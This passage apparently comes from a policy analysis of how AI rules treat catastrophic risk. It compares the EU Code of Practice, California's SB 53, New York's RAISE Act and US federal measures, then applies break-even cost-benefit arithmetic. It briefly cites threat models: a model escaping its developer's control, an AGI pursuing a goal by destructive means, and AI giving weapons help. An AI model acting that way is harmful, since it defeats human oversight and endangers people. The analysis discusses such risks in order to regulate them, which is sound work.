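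The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology also discussed existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or the collapse of civilization. It attributed this risk to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could be applied in any field requiring human-level intelligence. People might program an AGI to do something devastating, or it might pursue a useful goal by destructive means. The department concluded that building the capacity to regulate these risks was "prudent and sensible", and that AGI could also greatly improve society. It gave no probability for either outcome, so the most serious harm in the document had no effect on the totals.

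In the accompanying white paper, the UK government described its approach as a balanced way of weighing benefits against potential risks. If it chose this way, the table can be used to set limits on the values it used. Choosing the preferred option over doing nothing implies that it valued that option's unpriced benefits, including fewer harms and clearer rules, at £351 million or more. Rejecting the new regulator implies that it valued the regulator's further benefits at less than about £7.2 billion. These limits are far apart, but they are narrower than any an outsider could work out from the words "medium" and "high".

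### Numbers for the size of a harm

European lawmakers added rules for general-purpose AI models while negotiating the AI Act, after the Commission had finished its assessment. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The Commission's Code of Practice, published in July 2025 to help developers comply, comes closer than the other rules discussed here to requiring a risk tolerance. A developer that signs the safety chapter must set criteria, including a safety margin, for deciding whether each "systemic" risk, such as help with biological weapons, is acceptable. It may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

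Each developer writes its own criteria, though, normally as tiers based on a model's capabilities. It may estimate risks in numbers or in words such as "moderate". A developer could therefore comply by using capability thresholds much like the ones companies had already published. It must justify its decision to the EU's AI Office, but it has to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The Code doesn't require it to state the model's benefits.

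The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. According to a California Assembly analysis, the harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of several listed things, including giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human involvement, and escaping its developer's control.

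These numbers set how large a harm must be for the law to apply, but they don't limit its probability. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe as California defines it. At $13 million a life, the expected loss is about $6,600 a year if the catastrophe would kill 51 people, and the $1.04 trillion calculated earlier if it would kill everyone on Earth. Both risks meet the definition if they are foreseeable and material, and the law doesn't forbid a developer from imposing either.

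An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to the California Assembly. Lowering it to 50 brought smaller disasters under the law but still left open how much risk of any disaster is acceptable.

Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they handle catastrophic risk. According to CalMatters, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of certain risk assessments. The law exempts those summaries from public-records requests. Its opening findings mention AI's promise for medicine and climate science, but it doesn't require developers to estimate any benefit.

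New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed the first version of the RAISE Act. That version would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the harm also had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. That phrase is a test of legal responsibility and sets no numerical limit on probability.

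Because of the word "unreasonable", a developer defending a release might have had to explain what the model was good for. American courts often decide whether a risk was reasonable by weighing it against the burden of avoiding it and the usefulness of the activity. Governor Kathy Hochul later negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the bill close to California's law. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

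The federal government asks more of its own agencies. OMB memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, requires an agency to write an impact assessment before using "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The assessment must cover the expected benefits, backed by metrics or qualitative analysis, along with the costs and possible harms. An official must also accept the risk. An agency that wanted AI to flag fraudulent benefit claims, for example, would have to explain how much money or time it expected to save and how the system might wrongly cut off people's benefits.

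This rule is the only American one described here that requires anyone to state a benefit, but it sets no limit on risk and doesn't require agencies to publish their full assessments. It applies to agencies that use a model, not to the company that decides whether to release one. *The Great American AI Act*, a discussion draft of a federal bill from Rep. Obernolte's office, has a definition that refers to a model's "anticipated benefits and catastrophic risks" together.

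The White House has relied on voluntary arrangements for the most powerful models. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a framework under which the government reviews frontier models. On 9 September, advocates wrote in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished, and they urged President Trump to release it. They also objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to new models. If officials use a risk limit in those reviews, the public can't see it.

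On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor needs a standard to check a company against, but the press reports mention no shared risk limit that could serve as one.

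| Rule | How large a harm counts | How probable it may be | Must anyone state benefits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Types of risk, without a figure | Each developer's own criteria | No |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | No limit | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Close to California's definition | No limit | No |
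| OMB memorandum | Significant effects on rights or safety | No limit | Yes, for an agency's own use of AI |
| White House accord | None reported | None reported | None reported |

### Break-even analysis

A government that can't estimate a probability can still calculate what the probability would have to be. In break-even analysis, it asks how much a rule must lower the yearly probability of a harm for the rule's benefits to equal its costs:

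required fall in probability = (compliance cost + forgone benefits) ÷ loss if the harm occurs

American homeland-security officials have used this method for many rules because they can estimate the damage from a terrorist attack much better than its likelihood. In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security proposed national standards for driver's licenses that would cost about $23 billion over ten years, or $2.3 billion a year. For an attack on the scale of September 11, 2001, with immediate losses of $63.9 billion, the rule would break even if it lowered the yearly probability of such an attack by 3.6 percentage points (2.3 ÷ 63.9). When the department included longer-term economic damage, the loss rose to $374.7 billion and the required reduction fell to 0.6 points.

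A skeptic can test these figures without secret intelligence, because a rule can't remove more risk than existed without it. If attacks of that size would otherwise happen once every 50 years, the yearly probability is 2%. The first target would then be impossible, and the second would be met only if better licenses prevented about 30% of the attacks. People can sensibly debate whether licenses could do that.

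The same calculation works for AI. Suppose a safety rule costs developers $100 million a year and is meant to prevent a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. It breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability of the disaster by 100 million ÷ 1 trillion, or 1 in 10,000. The table keeps the compliance cost at $100 million and shows the reduction needed for other losses and amounts of forgone benefits.

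| Forgone benefits per year | Loss of $1 billion | Loss of $100 billion | Loss of $1 trillion | Loss of $20 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| $900 million | 100% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| $9.9 billion | Impossible | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,000 |
| $99.9 billion | Impossible | 100% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 200 |

California's definition covers property damage starting at $1 billion. A rule aimed only at disasters of that size would have to prevent one every ten years on average, even if it held back nothing useful. At the high end, Anthropic's figures implied that a pandemic like Covid-19 would cost roughly $20 trillion.

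Forgone benefits can matter far more than the cost of compliance. If the rule delays products worth $9.9 billion a year, the required reduction is a hundred times larger than if compliance were the only cost. The Commission and the British officials did not quantify most forgone benefits, especially the losses to people who would have used the systems.

British officials could have added a break-even figure to their assessment with one more calculation. Leaving out set-up costs, their preferred option has a net cost of about £40 million a year. If the disaster they feared would cost Britain £1 trillion, the option would pay for itself by lowering the yearly probability by about 1 in 25,000. The new regulator would cost about £840 million a year more, so it would have to lower the probability by a further 1 in 1,200 or so. From these figures, Parliament could have seen how much risk reduction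 it had to believe in to prefer one option to the other. The figures leave out everyday benefits that weren't priced, such as less discrimination, so they overstate how much either option would need to reduce the risk of disaster.

### Whether anyone can judge the answer

Break-even analysis lets a government avoid stating a risk's probability. But readers still need a rough idea of that probability to tell whether the break-even figure is plausible, and the figure won't persuade them otherwise. Cass Sunstein, who ran OIRA under President Obama, defended the method in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014), but he thought it most useful when an agency knows something about the range of possible values. For driver's licenses, the history of terrorism gives at least a rough range. For an AI disaster costing $1 trillion, one expert might put the yearly probability at 1% and another at 1 in 100,000.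 Suppose a rule must lower that probability by 1 in 10,000 to break even. If the first expert is right, the rule has to remove only a hundredth of the risk. If the second is right, it can't break even, because it would have to remove ten times the risk that exists.

The problem is worse for extinction. Against the $104 quadrillion loss calculated earlier, a rule costing $100 million breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability of extinction by about 1 in a billion. Adding $99.9 billion in forgone benefits raises the required reduction to only about 1 in a million. Nobody can tell whether a rule would achieve reductions that small, so supporters of nearly any rule could claim that it would. A rule could also raise the risk, for instance by slowing careful developers and leaving the lead to careless ones. The formula assumes that the rule lowers the risk, so an agency would have to defend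 that assumption separately.

An agency can make the figure easier to judge by breaking it into steps. Suppose the $100 million rule pays for outside tests of new models. If there is a 1% chance each year that a developer would release a model that causes the $1 trillion loss, the tests break even by stopping one such release in a hundred. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, they have to stop one in ten. Testers could get evidence about what share the tests would stop by planting known flaws in models and counting how many they find, though real flaws may be harder to find. People would still have to argue about the chance of such a release.
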